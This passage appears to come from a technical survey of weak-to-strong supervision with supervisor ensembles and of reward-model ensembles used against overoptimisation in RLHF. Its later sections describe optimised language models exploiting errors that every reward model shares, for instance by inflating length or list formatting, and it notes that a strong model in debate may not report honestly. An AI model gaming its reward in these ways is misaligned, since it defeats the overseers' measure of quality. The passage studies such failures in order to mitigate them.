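Clean labels can also correct the ensemble's confidence. These labels must not have been used to choose the weights, because weights usually look better on the examples used to fit them. In the example with A, B and C, A and B would agree against C on about 50 of 200 held-out items. Their shared answer would be right on about 31 of those, or 62%, with a standard error of seven points. That estimate is precise enough to reject the stated 96% and replace it with a figure close to the true accuracy.

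If one supervisor's errors are known to be independent of the others', a few clean labels can be used to estimate its accuracy, and the other accuracies can be calculated from that. Suppose clean labels show that C is 75% accurate, so a_C is 0.5. The average product of A's and C's votes is 0.30, so a_A is 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6. Likewise, a_B is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4. These values give the true accuracies of 80% and 70% without using the misleading agreement between A and B. Establishing C's independence still requires knowledge of how C works, or clean labels on which all three can be compared.

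### How many clean labels are enough

Suppose someone wants to know whether a supervisor with 75% accuracy is better than one with 70%, and checks both on n clean labels. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference in measured accuracy is

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / n] = √(0.3975 / n).

With 100 labels this is 6.3 points, which is larger than the true difference of five. The worse supervisor would come out ahead about one time in five. For a difference of five points to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, n must be

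0.3975 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 611.

Even then, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below five points as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,250 labels.

Correlated errors make this comparison easier when both supervisors label the same items, because the items they both get wrong cancel out of the difference. With an error correlation of 0.4, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference falls to about 750.

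Clean labels are much more useful for finding bad supervisors than for ranking similar ones. About 55 give an 80% chance of telling a supervisor with 75% accuracy from one that guesses. They can also reveal dependence between supervisors. If A and B made independent errors, they would both be wrong on about 12 of 200 items, but because they share mistakes, the expected number is 25.

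## Training a stronger model on several weak supervisors

A student model trained on combined labels learns some of their remaining errors but not others, so the most accurate labels do not always produce the best student.

### Which errors a student inherits

A student may fail to copy a supervisor's error because it stops training before it has memorised scattered mistakes, or because it cannot express the error. Suppose a student scores essays from their vocabulary and grammar alone. It can fully copy its supervisors' bias towards essays with rare words, but it can copy a bias towards long essays only to the extent that long essays also differ in vocabulary or grammar.

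Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, an unrefereed preprint, work out what happens when the student has a fixed set of features and fits a linear combination of them to the labels by least squares. A supervisor's error then splits into two uncorrelated parts. The *inherited* part is what some combination of the student's features can reproduce, and the *filtered* part is the rest. Because the parts are uncorrelated, their mean squared sizes add up:

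supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error.

With enough examples, the student reproduces all of the inherited part and none of the filtered part. It may also have an error of its own, because its features may not be able to express the whole truth. If the floor is the error that would remain after training on true labels,

student's error = floor + inherited error.

The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when the filtered error is larger than the floor.

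Li and Cai give an example with two possible worlds. In both, the floor is 2 and the two supervisors have squared errors of 8 and 2. The worlds differ only in which supervisor's error the student can reproduce.

| World and supervisor | Supervisor's error | Inherited error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, supervisor A | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| World 1, supervisor B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| World 1, average | 5 | 1 | 3 |
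| World 2, supervisor A | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| World 2, supervisor B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| World 2, average | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The supervisors' average error is 5 in both worlds, but the students' average error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In World 1, the less accurate supervisor trains the better student.

This also limits what people can learn from a student's misfit, the part of its labels that it fails to reproduce. If the student's features can express the truth, the floor is zero and the misfit is exactly the error that the student filtered out. Charikar and colleagues tie the student's improvement to the misfit in this case. If the floor is above zero, the misfit also contains parts of the truth that the student cannot learn, so a large misfit may be a good or a bad sign.

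A student that does not fit its labels as closely as it can is sometimes more accurate when trained on wrong labels than on true ones, because the supervisor's error can cancel its own. Suppose regularisation makes a student's predictions half as large as its labels, and the true value is 1. With true labels, the student predicts 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. If a supervisor wrongly gives the label 2, the student predicts 1, which is correct.

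### Why better labels may not train a better student

Averaging several supervisors removes errors specific to individual supervisors, while the stronger model filters out supervisor errors it cannot represent. If these are largely the same errors, the ensemble adds little.

For example, suppose each supervisor's error has a variance of 100, of which 30 is shared and 70 is member-specific. If a student trained on one supervisor reproduces 20 of the shared part and 10 of the member-specific part, it inherits an error variance of 30. Averaging ten supervisors reduces the error variance in the labels by 63%, from 100 to 37 (30 + 70/10), but reduces the variance the student inherits by only 30%, from 30 to 21 (20 + 10/10). If the student instead reproduced all of the member-specific part and none of the shared part, averaging would reduce its inherited variance from 70 to 7.

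This may help explain why resampled copies of one model work poorly as a group of supervisors. Bagging mostly varies the errors that depend on a few training examples, and a large student may ignore many of those errors on its own. Sang and colleagues bagged copies of GPT-2, and later researchers describe the gains as limited.

The same reasoning changes which supervisors should get the most weight. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 5, of which the student inherits 4, and supervisor B has an error of 20, of which the student inherits 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, B should get more weight than A, even though A is more accurate.

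| Weights for A and B | Error of the combined labels | Error the student inherits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (best for the labels) | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (best for the student) | 13.0 | 0.8 |

The weights that produce the most accurate labels leave the student with over three times as much inherited error as the best weights for that student, and with more than equal weights would. Li and Cai prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. Whether adding another supervisor helps also depends on how the error the student inherits from it varies with the error inherited from the ensemble. Two supervisors whose labels look redundant may therefore both be useful to a particular student.

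The supervisors' labels and the predictions of students trained on them are not enough to determine the best weights. Li and Cai show this with a second pair of worlds that have identical labels and student predictions but different true answers. A student trained on the first supervisor has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other.

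If the student is linear, a few clean labels can be enough to choose how to weight the supervisors. Training a linear student on a weighted mixture of the supervisors' labels gives the same model as training one student per supervisor and mixing the students with those weights. With five supervisors, you can therefore train five students once and use the clean labels only to choose four weights, which determine the fifth. If labels are +1 or −1 and unlabelled data are unlimited, Li and Cai's bound on the expected excess squared error is 4/n for n clean labels, or 0.02 for 200 labels, however many features the student has.

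These results assume squared error and a student with fixed features, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one simulated ensemble, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. Li and Cai do not establish how often real supervisors make structured errors. Fine-tuning a whole language model also changes its features, so the model may learn to represent an error that its original features would have filtered out.

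### Averaged losses and a Dirichlet model

Cui and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-7B on labels from five small models that were 68.5% to 73.1% accurate. The simplest method averages Qwen-7B's loss over the five labels for each item.

Their main proposal, Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, has the student predict a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. The student outputs a positive number for each answer, α_yes and α_no. Its probability of "yes" is

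α_yes / (α_yes + α_no),

and the sum of the two numbers shows how much evidence it claims to have. Outputs of 3 and 2 give a probability of 60%, and so do 30 and 20, but the larger numbers claim ten times as much evidence.

For a "yes" label, the main term in the loss is

−log[α_yes / (α_yes + α_no)].

This is ordinary cross-entropy, so by itself it would train the student the same way as averaging the losses on the same labels. The Dirichlet model changes the training only by adding a penalty on evidence for the answer that a label contradicts. A "yes" label pulls α_no towards 1, and a "no" label does the same to α_yes. α_yes can therefore grow freely if all the supervisors' labels are "yes", but if the labels are split, the penalty holds both numbers down and keeps the student's confidence low. The method also weights each possible label by the probability that the supervisor assigned to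 it.

Cui and colleagues tested every method with and without an *auxiliary loss*, which Burns and colleagues had introduced to let a student trust its own judgement:

loss = (1 − γ) × loss on the weak labels + γ × loss on the student's own current answer.

The weight γ starts at zero and rises during training. With cross-entropy loss and a γ of 0.6, a student that favours "yes" on an item labelled "no" in effect trains towards a 60% probability of "yes". The auxiliary loss can therefore stop a student from copying a mistake it has not yet learned, but it also reinforces any mistake the student already makes.

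| Source of the labels | Student's accuracy without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five supervisors, averaged losses | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Five supervisors, Dirichlet model | 83.1% | 86.6% |

The ceiling was 89.8%. Without the auxiliary loss, which lets the student also learn from its own answers, all the methods did about as well as the best single supervisor. With it, the Dirichlet model beat that supervisor by 2.3 points and averaging by 1.3.

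Each figure is the mean of three training runs. The Dirichlet model did better in every run, but its lead over averaging was about 13 of the 1,000 test questions. A smaller test on CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, showed the same pattern with three supervisors. The best single supervisor gave 68.7% and the Dirichlet model 69.4% without the auxiliary loss, compared with 73.1% and 76.0% with it.

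Comparing an ensemble with the best single supervisor also assumes that someone knows which supervisor is best. Students trained on a single supervisor averaged 80.9% across the five supervisors without the auxiliary loss and 82.9% with it. Averaging the losses scored more than two points higher in each case, so it was useful protection against choosing a poor supervisor.

The supervisors' accuracy was an unreliable guide to that choice. OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B were 69.9% and 68.5% accurate, but their students reached 84.1% and 79.3% with the auxiliary loss. TinyLlama was the most accurate of the five supervisors, but its student reached 83.8%, slightly below OPT's. Pythia's errors may have been easier for its student to copy, which would explain these differences, but the experiment did not test this.

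### From verdicts to written answers

In a second task, the models extracted details from commands to a home assistant. For the command "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", for example, the expected output listed the time. The student was Llama-2-7B. The score was a version of F1 that gives partial credit.

Combining written answers is harder than combining verdicts, because models divide the same text into different *tokens*, the word fragments they read and write. Cui and colleagues multiplied a supervisor's token probabilities to get a probability for each whole word, then divided it among the student's tokens for that word. Training the student on the supervisors' answers as if they were certain, instead of using these probabilities, lowered F1 from 72.1 to 65.6.

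TinyLlama's results again show that a more accurate supervisor can produce a weaker student. Its F1 was 67.6, the second highest of the five, but its student scored 66.7, or 65.8 with the auxiliary loss. BLOOM had the lowest F1, 65.1, and its student scored 69.0, or 68.4 with the auxiliary loss.

The aggregation rule determined how much one poor supervisor could harm the student. In *joint decoding*, each supervisor proposes five answers, all the supervisors score every proposal, and the student trains on the one with the highest combined score. This gave the student an F1 of 70.3 with three supervisors but only 67.1 with five. When TinyLlama could propose answers but not score them, F1 recovered to 70.6. Averaging losses without the auxiliary loss gave an F1 of 71.1 with three supervisors and 71.6 with five. The Dirichlet model with the auxiliary loss reached 72.1. The best student trained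 on a single supervisor scored 70.2.

Cui and colleagues say they set the weights in this task according to the weak models' performance, but they gave TinyLlama 0.1 and BLOOM 0.3, even though TinyLlama had the higher F1 score. The weights correspond more closely to how well each supervisor's student did, which nobody could know without true answers. The choice of weights probably accounts for little of the gain, since equal weights gave 71.5 instead of 72.1, a difference well within the variation between runs.

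### Why averaged PGR is a poor comparison

PGR can rank the students of different supervisors in the wrong order. OPT's student had a PGR of 0.714 and BLOOM's had 0.677, although BLOOM's student was slightly more accurate. OPT's student had the higher PGR because OPT itself was less accurate, so the student's gain was measured from a lower baseline.

Averaging PGR over an ensemble's supervisors, as Cui and colleagues do, has the same problem. The student trained using the Dirichlet model with three supervisors had 85.0% accuracy and a PGR of 0.756, while the student trained using averaging with five supervisors had a higher accuracy, 85.3%, but a lower PGR, 0.754. The two added supervisors were the most accurate of the five, so they raised the average baseline and lowered the PGR of any given student.

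The paper reports that the Dirichlet model with five supervisors scored 0.828, 16% better than the best single model, OPT, which scored 0.714. If PGR is instead measured against the best supervisor's accuracy of 73.1% in every case, it is 0.81 for the Dirichlet model, 0.73 for averaging and 0.67 for the best student trained on a single supervisor. The Dirichlet model's gain over that student is then about 20%, so the averaged score does not always overstate an ensemble's advantage.

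### How far the five supervisors complement one another

Cui and colleagues found that pairs of their supervisors agreed on about 75% of the test items. They call this low and conclude that the supervisors complement each other well. They do not report an error correlation, but their figures imply one.

The supervisors' average accuracy was 71.2%. On yes-or-no items, two independent supervisors with that accuracy would agree 59% of the time, because they would both be right on 50.7% of items and both wrong on 8.3%. With equal error rates p, the share of items on which two supervisors disagree is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Setting this to 25% gives

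1 − ρ = 0.25 / (2 × 0.288 × 0.712) = 0.61,

so the correlation is about 0.39. The effective number of members is

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.39) = 1.95.

The five supervisors were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones, and their error correlation was almost the same as that of Kohli's nine much larger judges. The estimate of about two does not depend on the exact level of agreement, since the effective number would be 2.2 if pairs agreed on 72% of items and 1.75 if they agreed on 78%.

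The ensemble may still have helped, since two independent supervisors are better than one. But its five models shared many errors even though they came from different families, so there is little reason to expect that adding more models of the same kind would keep improving the student. Cui and colleagues expect that it would, but they tested no more than five.

Goel and colleagues trained strong students, each on the labels of a single weak supervisor. The students gained more on tasks where their answers had been less similar to the supervisor's before training, which suggests that supervisors pass on knowledge the student lacks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that weak labels only bring out what a strong model already knows, and Goel and colleagues therefore argue that the usual ceiling on student performance may be too low. The evidence is a correlation across tasks and models,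 so some other difference between the tasks could also contribute to the larger gains.

Choosing an ensemble's supervisors only for how much they differ from one another may therefore overlook errors they share with the student. Five supervisors that share the student's misconceptions would be poor teachers even if their other errors were independent, because neither the vote nor the student would remove those misconceptions.

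### Boosting weak models token by token

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, Findings of the ACL, 2026) trains each new supervisor on the mistakes of those before it so that the supervisors differ. The method adapts AdaBoost to language models by treating every token of an answer as a separate training example.

1. Give every answer token in a labelled dataset the same weight.
2. Draw tokens at random according to their weights and train a weak model to predict them.
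3. Calculate the model's weighted error rate ε on the tokens, and give the model a voting weight of α = log[(1 − ε)/ε] + log[ε₀/(1 − ε₀)], where ε₀ is the error rate before any training on the task.
4. Multiply the weight of each token the model got wrong by e^α, rescale all the weights so that they add up to one, and return to step 2.

AdaBoost uses only the first part of α, which is negative when a model is wrong more than half the time. That would rule out many useful language models, since they choose each token from thousands. The second part makes α positive whenever the new model does better than the untrained one. If ε₀ is 60% and ε is 30%, each wrong token counts 3.5 times as much in the next round. The process stops after five models, or earlier if a new model is no better than the untrained one.

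To answer a new question, the ensemble adds its members' probabilities for the next token, weighted by α, and samples a token from the sum. Every member then continues from that token. On multiple-choice questions, the option closest to the generated answer becomes the label for the student.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B supervisors and a Qwen2.5-7B student. ARC has school science questions, Quartz has questions about relationships such as how one quantity changes with another, and Math-mc has mathematics problems. In the bottom two rows, the supervisors trained on easy questions and the tests used hard ones.

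| Test | Single supervisor | Boosted ensemble | Student without weak labels | Student of single supervisor | Student of ensemble | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Quartz | 81.3% | 85.2% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-mc | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
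| Quartz, easy to hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

In the first three tests, the ensemble was 2.3 to 4.0 points more accurate than a single supervisor, and its student improved by 2.0 to 3.2 points. The student kept 65% of the gain on ARC, 80% on Quartz and 93% on Math-mc. This is fairly direct evidence that a student can benefit from better combined labels. The results were less consistent on hard questions, where the student kept less than half of the gain on ARC but improved by more than its supervisors did on Quartz.

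The student trained on the supervisors' correctly labelled data as well as on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which the student received only weak labels. The column for a student without weak labels gives the accuracy from the correct labels alone. Adding a single supervisor's labels raised that accuracy by at most 1.5 points, while adding the ensemble's labels raised it by 1.3 to 4.6 points.

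The method also needs correct labels to calculate each model's errors, and a held-out labelled set to decide how many models to combine. When Agrawal and colleagues gave five 3B models equal weight, the ensemble was no better than a single model on ARC and about five points worse on Quartz and Math-mc. Wrong labels would be a greater problem, as they are for AdaBoost.

Agrawal and colleagues also claim to prove that the ensemble's training error falls exponentially as models are added. The proof bounds the error by a product with one factor for each model. Each factor is derived from (1 − ε)/(1 − ε₀), and the proof requires this ratio to be below 1. But a model is added only when ε is smaller than ε₀, which makes the ratio greater than 1. With the error rates in the example above, it is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Support for the method therefore comes only from the experiments.

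### Assigning each example to a specialist

Combining every supervisor's answer works poorly when only one of them knows the subject. On a medical question, for example, a lawyer and an engineer could easily outvote a doctor. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) instead choose one specialist for each example, without access to true labels.

The method first trains the student on labels from a generalist supervisor. The correct answers are unknown, so it uses the student's predictions to choose among specialist supervisors. For each example, it picks the specialist that gives the highest probability to the student's prediction and uses that specialist's label. It then retrains the student on the new labels and repeats the process with a larger set of narrower specialists.

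The specialist's label can still correct the student, as long as the student gets the general subject right. Suppose the student labels a photograph of a Norwich terrier "Norfolk terrier". A dog specialist will probably give "Norfolk terrier" a higher probability than a vehicle specialist would, so the method assigns the photograph to the dog specialist, which may then label it correctly.

Some examples will be too hard for every specialist, so Liu and Alahi remove labels that conflict strongly with the student's predictions. They also compare students trained on one specialist's area with a student trained on all areas. They avoid existing methods for estimating the noise rate because these assume that models or examples are independent, and because the resulting estimates differed greatly from the noise observed in weak supervisors.

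They report an improvement of more than 15% over a single supervisor on the image-recognition task that Burns and colleagues used. The supervisors were based on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student on a much more capable vision model. The test favours specialists to some extent, since images are easy to divide by subject. It is less clear how to divide judgements about whether an answer is honest or a plan is safe.

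Using the student's own predictions can also reinforce its errors. If the generalist has taught the student to mistake a kind of animal for a vehicle, the method may assign photographs of that animal to the vehicle specialist, whose labels could then confirm the mistake. The consistency checks would not detect this, because the specialist's labels would match the student's predictions.

### A weak ensemble that judges debates

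*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li, 2025) combines what the supervisors already know, as the methods above do, but also gives them information from the strong model. Two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers to a question. The supervisors are small models that read these arguments and learn from true labels to judge which answer is right. They then use such arguments to label new questions, and the strong model trains on their combined labels.

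Researchers use debate because the strong model may have information that the supervisors lack but cannot be trusted to report it honestly. An opponent has an incentive to point out false claims, which makes lying riskier. Debates are long, however, and a single small model often makes poor use of them. Lang and colleagues found that combining several judges gave a more robust estimate of the right answer, and that debate and ensembling together improved the student on the language tasks from Burns and colleagues' benchmark.

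Unlike averaging, debate could correct an error that all the supervisors share, if one side raises a fact that none of them had considered. But when the supervisors all rely on arguments from the same strong model, a persuasive falsehood that neither side exposes can lead them all to the same new error, and the student would then be trained on labels that repeat its own mistake.

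## Reward model ensembles under optimisation

A reward model can rank almost every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor target for optimisation, because a search for high scores finds the few answers that the model overrates.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers from a language model is worthless, but the reward model scores it above every good answer. If the reward model makes no other mistakes, it picks the better of two random answers about 99.8% of the time. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers to each question and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping a worthless answer is 1.6% with 16 answers, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000.

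Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can optimise the reward more strongly still, because it trains the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. It slows the optimisation but does not correct the reward model's errors.

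*Overoptimisation* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which also labelled the training data for smaller "proxy" reward models. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

### Mean, minimum and uncertainty penalty

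If the members of an ensemble overrate different answers, combining their scores should make those answers harder to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine them: the mean of the members' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The table shows the result of each rule for four invented answers, with λ at 0.5.

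| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7.0 | 5 | −1.0 |
| D | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Among A, B and C, the mean picks B and the other two rules pick A. If D is a bad answer with a feature that all five members overrate, every rule picks D over the rest, since the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error.

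The mean relies on errors offsetting one another, so one large overestimate can still make it too high. The minimum does not overrate an answer if at least one member scores it correctly or too low, but one mistaken low score can rule out a good answer. The variance penalty assumes that members disagree most about the answers they overrate. An unusually high score increases the penalty just as an unusually low one does, which is why C's penalised score is below every member's score.

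Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. They imagine an opponent who can make low rewards more likely, at a cost that depends on a constant β. The worst result the opponent can achieve is

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r runs over the members' scores. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so a β of 1 corresponds to a λ of 0.5. At that value the exact formula gives B 2.6, close to its penalised score, but it gives C 5.2. The penalty is therefore a poor approximation when one member scores far above the others.

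Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as β, though they allow the two to differ and their argument for this default is theoretical. Coste and colleagues often set the KL weight to 0.01, which would imply a λ of 50, a hundred times the value they found to work best in best-of-n selection. Such a large penalty would also depend on a poor estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues note that with five members and normally distributed scores, the standard error of that estimate is about 71% of the variance itself.

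The minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, using the formula

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Training depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so a member could subtract 10 from its scores for every answer to one question and fit the data equally well. The ensemble's minimum for that question would then always be that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

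### Ensembles trained on randomly flipped labels

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same labels. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. In one condition the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

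In the main best-of-n test, ensembles of reward models with 44 million parameters each chose among up to 12,500 answers. All three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The abstract gives the largest gain as 70%. The mean was the only rule that led to overoptimisation, and it did so only with noisy labels.

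These percentages are hard to interpret, because adding a constant to every gold score would change them without changing which answers are better. The improvement looks more modest when measured by win rate. With noisy labels, the ensembles' choices beat those of single reward models about 58% of the time under all three rules. When the members had 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the uncertainty penalty.

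In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or applying the uncertainty penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The members' disagreement suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained on the mean score, but by only 20% with an uncertainty penalty. Training on the mean moved the language model towards answers that some members scored much higher than others. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member usually helped little.

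Coste and colleagues also found that a reward model's average error on held-out data did not predict whether it was vulnerable to overoptimisation. With clean labels, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks. They also made the ensemble members differ more by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. The seed determined a model's starting weights and the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

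These reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they ranked pairs of summaries correctly 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they did not.

Using one reward model to select the best of 64 summaries raised that model's score by 2.21. The same selection raised the scores from reward models with the same pretraining by 1.96, and from those with different pretraining by 1.68. Part of the gain was therefore specific to one reward model, and another part to the pretrained model it came from. An ensemble whose members share their pretraining can average out the first part but not the second.

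The next table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised language model, according to a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble had five members.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning, mean | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
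| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

At the largest size, ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds raised the win rate by 2.0 points over a single model, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds raised it by 4.7. Taking the mean of the members' rewards worked best at the two larger sizes. At the smallest size, taking the minimum was slightly better than the mean, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean was better still, at 73.1%.

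An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining scored 85.0%, about the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 85.3%. Their total parameter counts are similar, so the ensemble had no clear advantage over one larger model on this test.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at the largest model size with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data. It also rated ensembles above single models. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining were significantly better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning for summaries, but not for responses to requests for help.

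The limits of the ensembles were clearer under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, reducing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score for summaries by 1.39 when training used a single reward model. The score fell by 0.92 when training used the mean of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and by 0.45 when the five models had different pretraining seeds. The pretraining ensemble, which was the most varied, thus prevented about two thirds of the decline seen with a single model.

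### Failures that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the optimised outputs differed from the training data. In the data for helpful conversation, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with each of three of its five members used alone.

People had slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more from the original post. Optimisation exaggerated both features. With the ensemble, the summaries and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post both became about twice as long.

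The third task rewarded summaries for containing only claims that the source supported. All the ensemble members gave high scores to short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembling helped only slightly, and varying the pretraining seed helped little more than varying the fine-tuning seed.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how reward models extrapolate. The members may disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but optimisation can move the outputs far from that boundary, into a region where all the members make the same mistake. Disagreement is low there because no training examples contradict the shared rule.

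### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The labels are probably the most important difference. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model both defined the right answer and supplied the labels, so the only label errors were random flips. Human preferences can also systematically favour length or a particular format. An ensemble can reduce the effect of random flips, but not of this kind of bias.

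Coste and colleagues mainly tracked the gold score, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs for specific changes in style. If a gold model gave lists higher scores, an increase in lists would not have shown up as a drop in the gold score.

Their measurements of reinforcement learning also differ. Coste and colleagues recorded the score and the KL divergence from the original model as training progressed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate models with different KL penalties, each roughly to convergence. They argue that measuring midway through training can underestimate the score the language model could reach at the same KL divergence.

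The papers disagree less about aggregation rules than they seem to. Conservative rules had their clearest advantage in Coste's tests with small reward models and noisy labels, and Eisenstein also found them slightly better for summaries with the smallest reward models. In both, the members' scores probably contained a lot of member-specific error, which shows up as disagreement that a conservative rule can penalise. As the members become more accurate, a conservative rule has less of this error to remove and may reject more good answers.

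### A bound for the best of K answers

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much the score of a selected answer can exceed its true quality. Suppose the ensemble's mean score picks the best of K candidates, and its errors z₁ to z_K are normal with mean zero and variance v. The error of the selected answer cannot be larger than the largest of these errors. For any positive number t,

e^(t × largest error) ≤ e^(tz₁) + … + e^(tz_K).

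Each term on the right has an expected value of e^(t²v/2), so the whole sum has an expected value of K × e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

expected largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t is √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K).

The candidates' errors do not have to be independent. A constant offset would simply add to the overstatement.

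The variance of the members' average error, v, depends on how correlated their errors are. If each member's error has a variance of 1, v for four members is 0.25 when their errors are uncorrelated and 0.70 when the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, adding members cannot reduce v below 0.60.

| Candidates | One member | Four, uncorrelated | Four, correlation 0.6 | Unlimited, correlation 0.6 |
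|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.18 | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 1.86 | 3.11 | 2.88 |
| 12,500 | 4.34 | 2.17 | 3.63 | 3.36 |

The bound also shows how much extra search an ensemble allows. Four uncorrelated members choosing among 65,536 candidates have the same bound as one member choosing among 16. With a correlation of 0.6, four members reach that bound at about 52 candidates, and even an unlimited number of members would reach it at about 100.

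Choosing the wrong candidate can lower expected quality by up to twice the bound, because the ensemble may score the best answer too low and the selected one too high. Typical losses are smaller. In simulations with 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound.

The normal model explains overstatement but not the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. If quality and error are independent and both normal with a variance of 1, the best-scoring of 16 independent answers scores about 2.50 above average, half from error and half from quality. More candidates would raise both halves, so quality would keep improving. For quality to fall, errors must become relatively more common among the highest scores, as with the one-in-a-thousand worthless answers. Afrin and Shihab's bound assumes that large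 errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v, which excludes the most dangerous version of this case.

The amount of preference data also limits what optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons are available, a random answer is relevant to a given question with probability p, and the KL divergence is at most D, the average gain in true reward is at most

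σ√(2 × min[D, log(1 + 2pM)]).

With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, the second term is about 6.4, so the bound stops rising once the KL divergence exceeds that value. Doubling the data raises this threshold by only about 0.7. The bound holds for any use of the comparisons, so it applies to any ensemble whose only information about quality comes from them.

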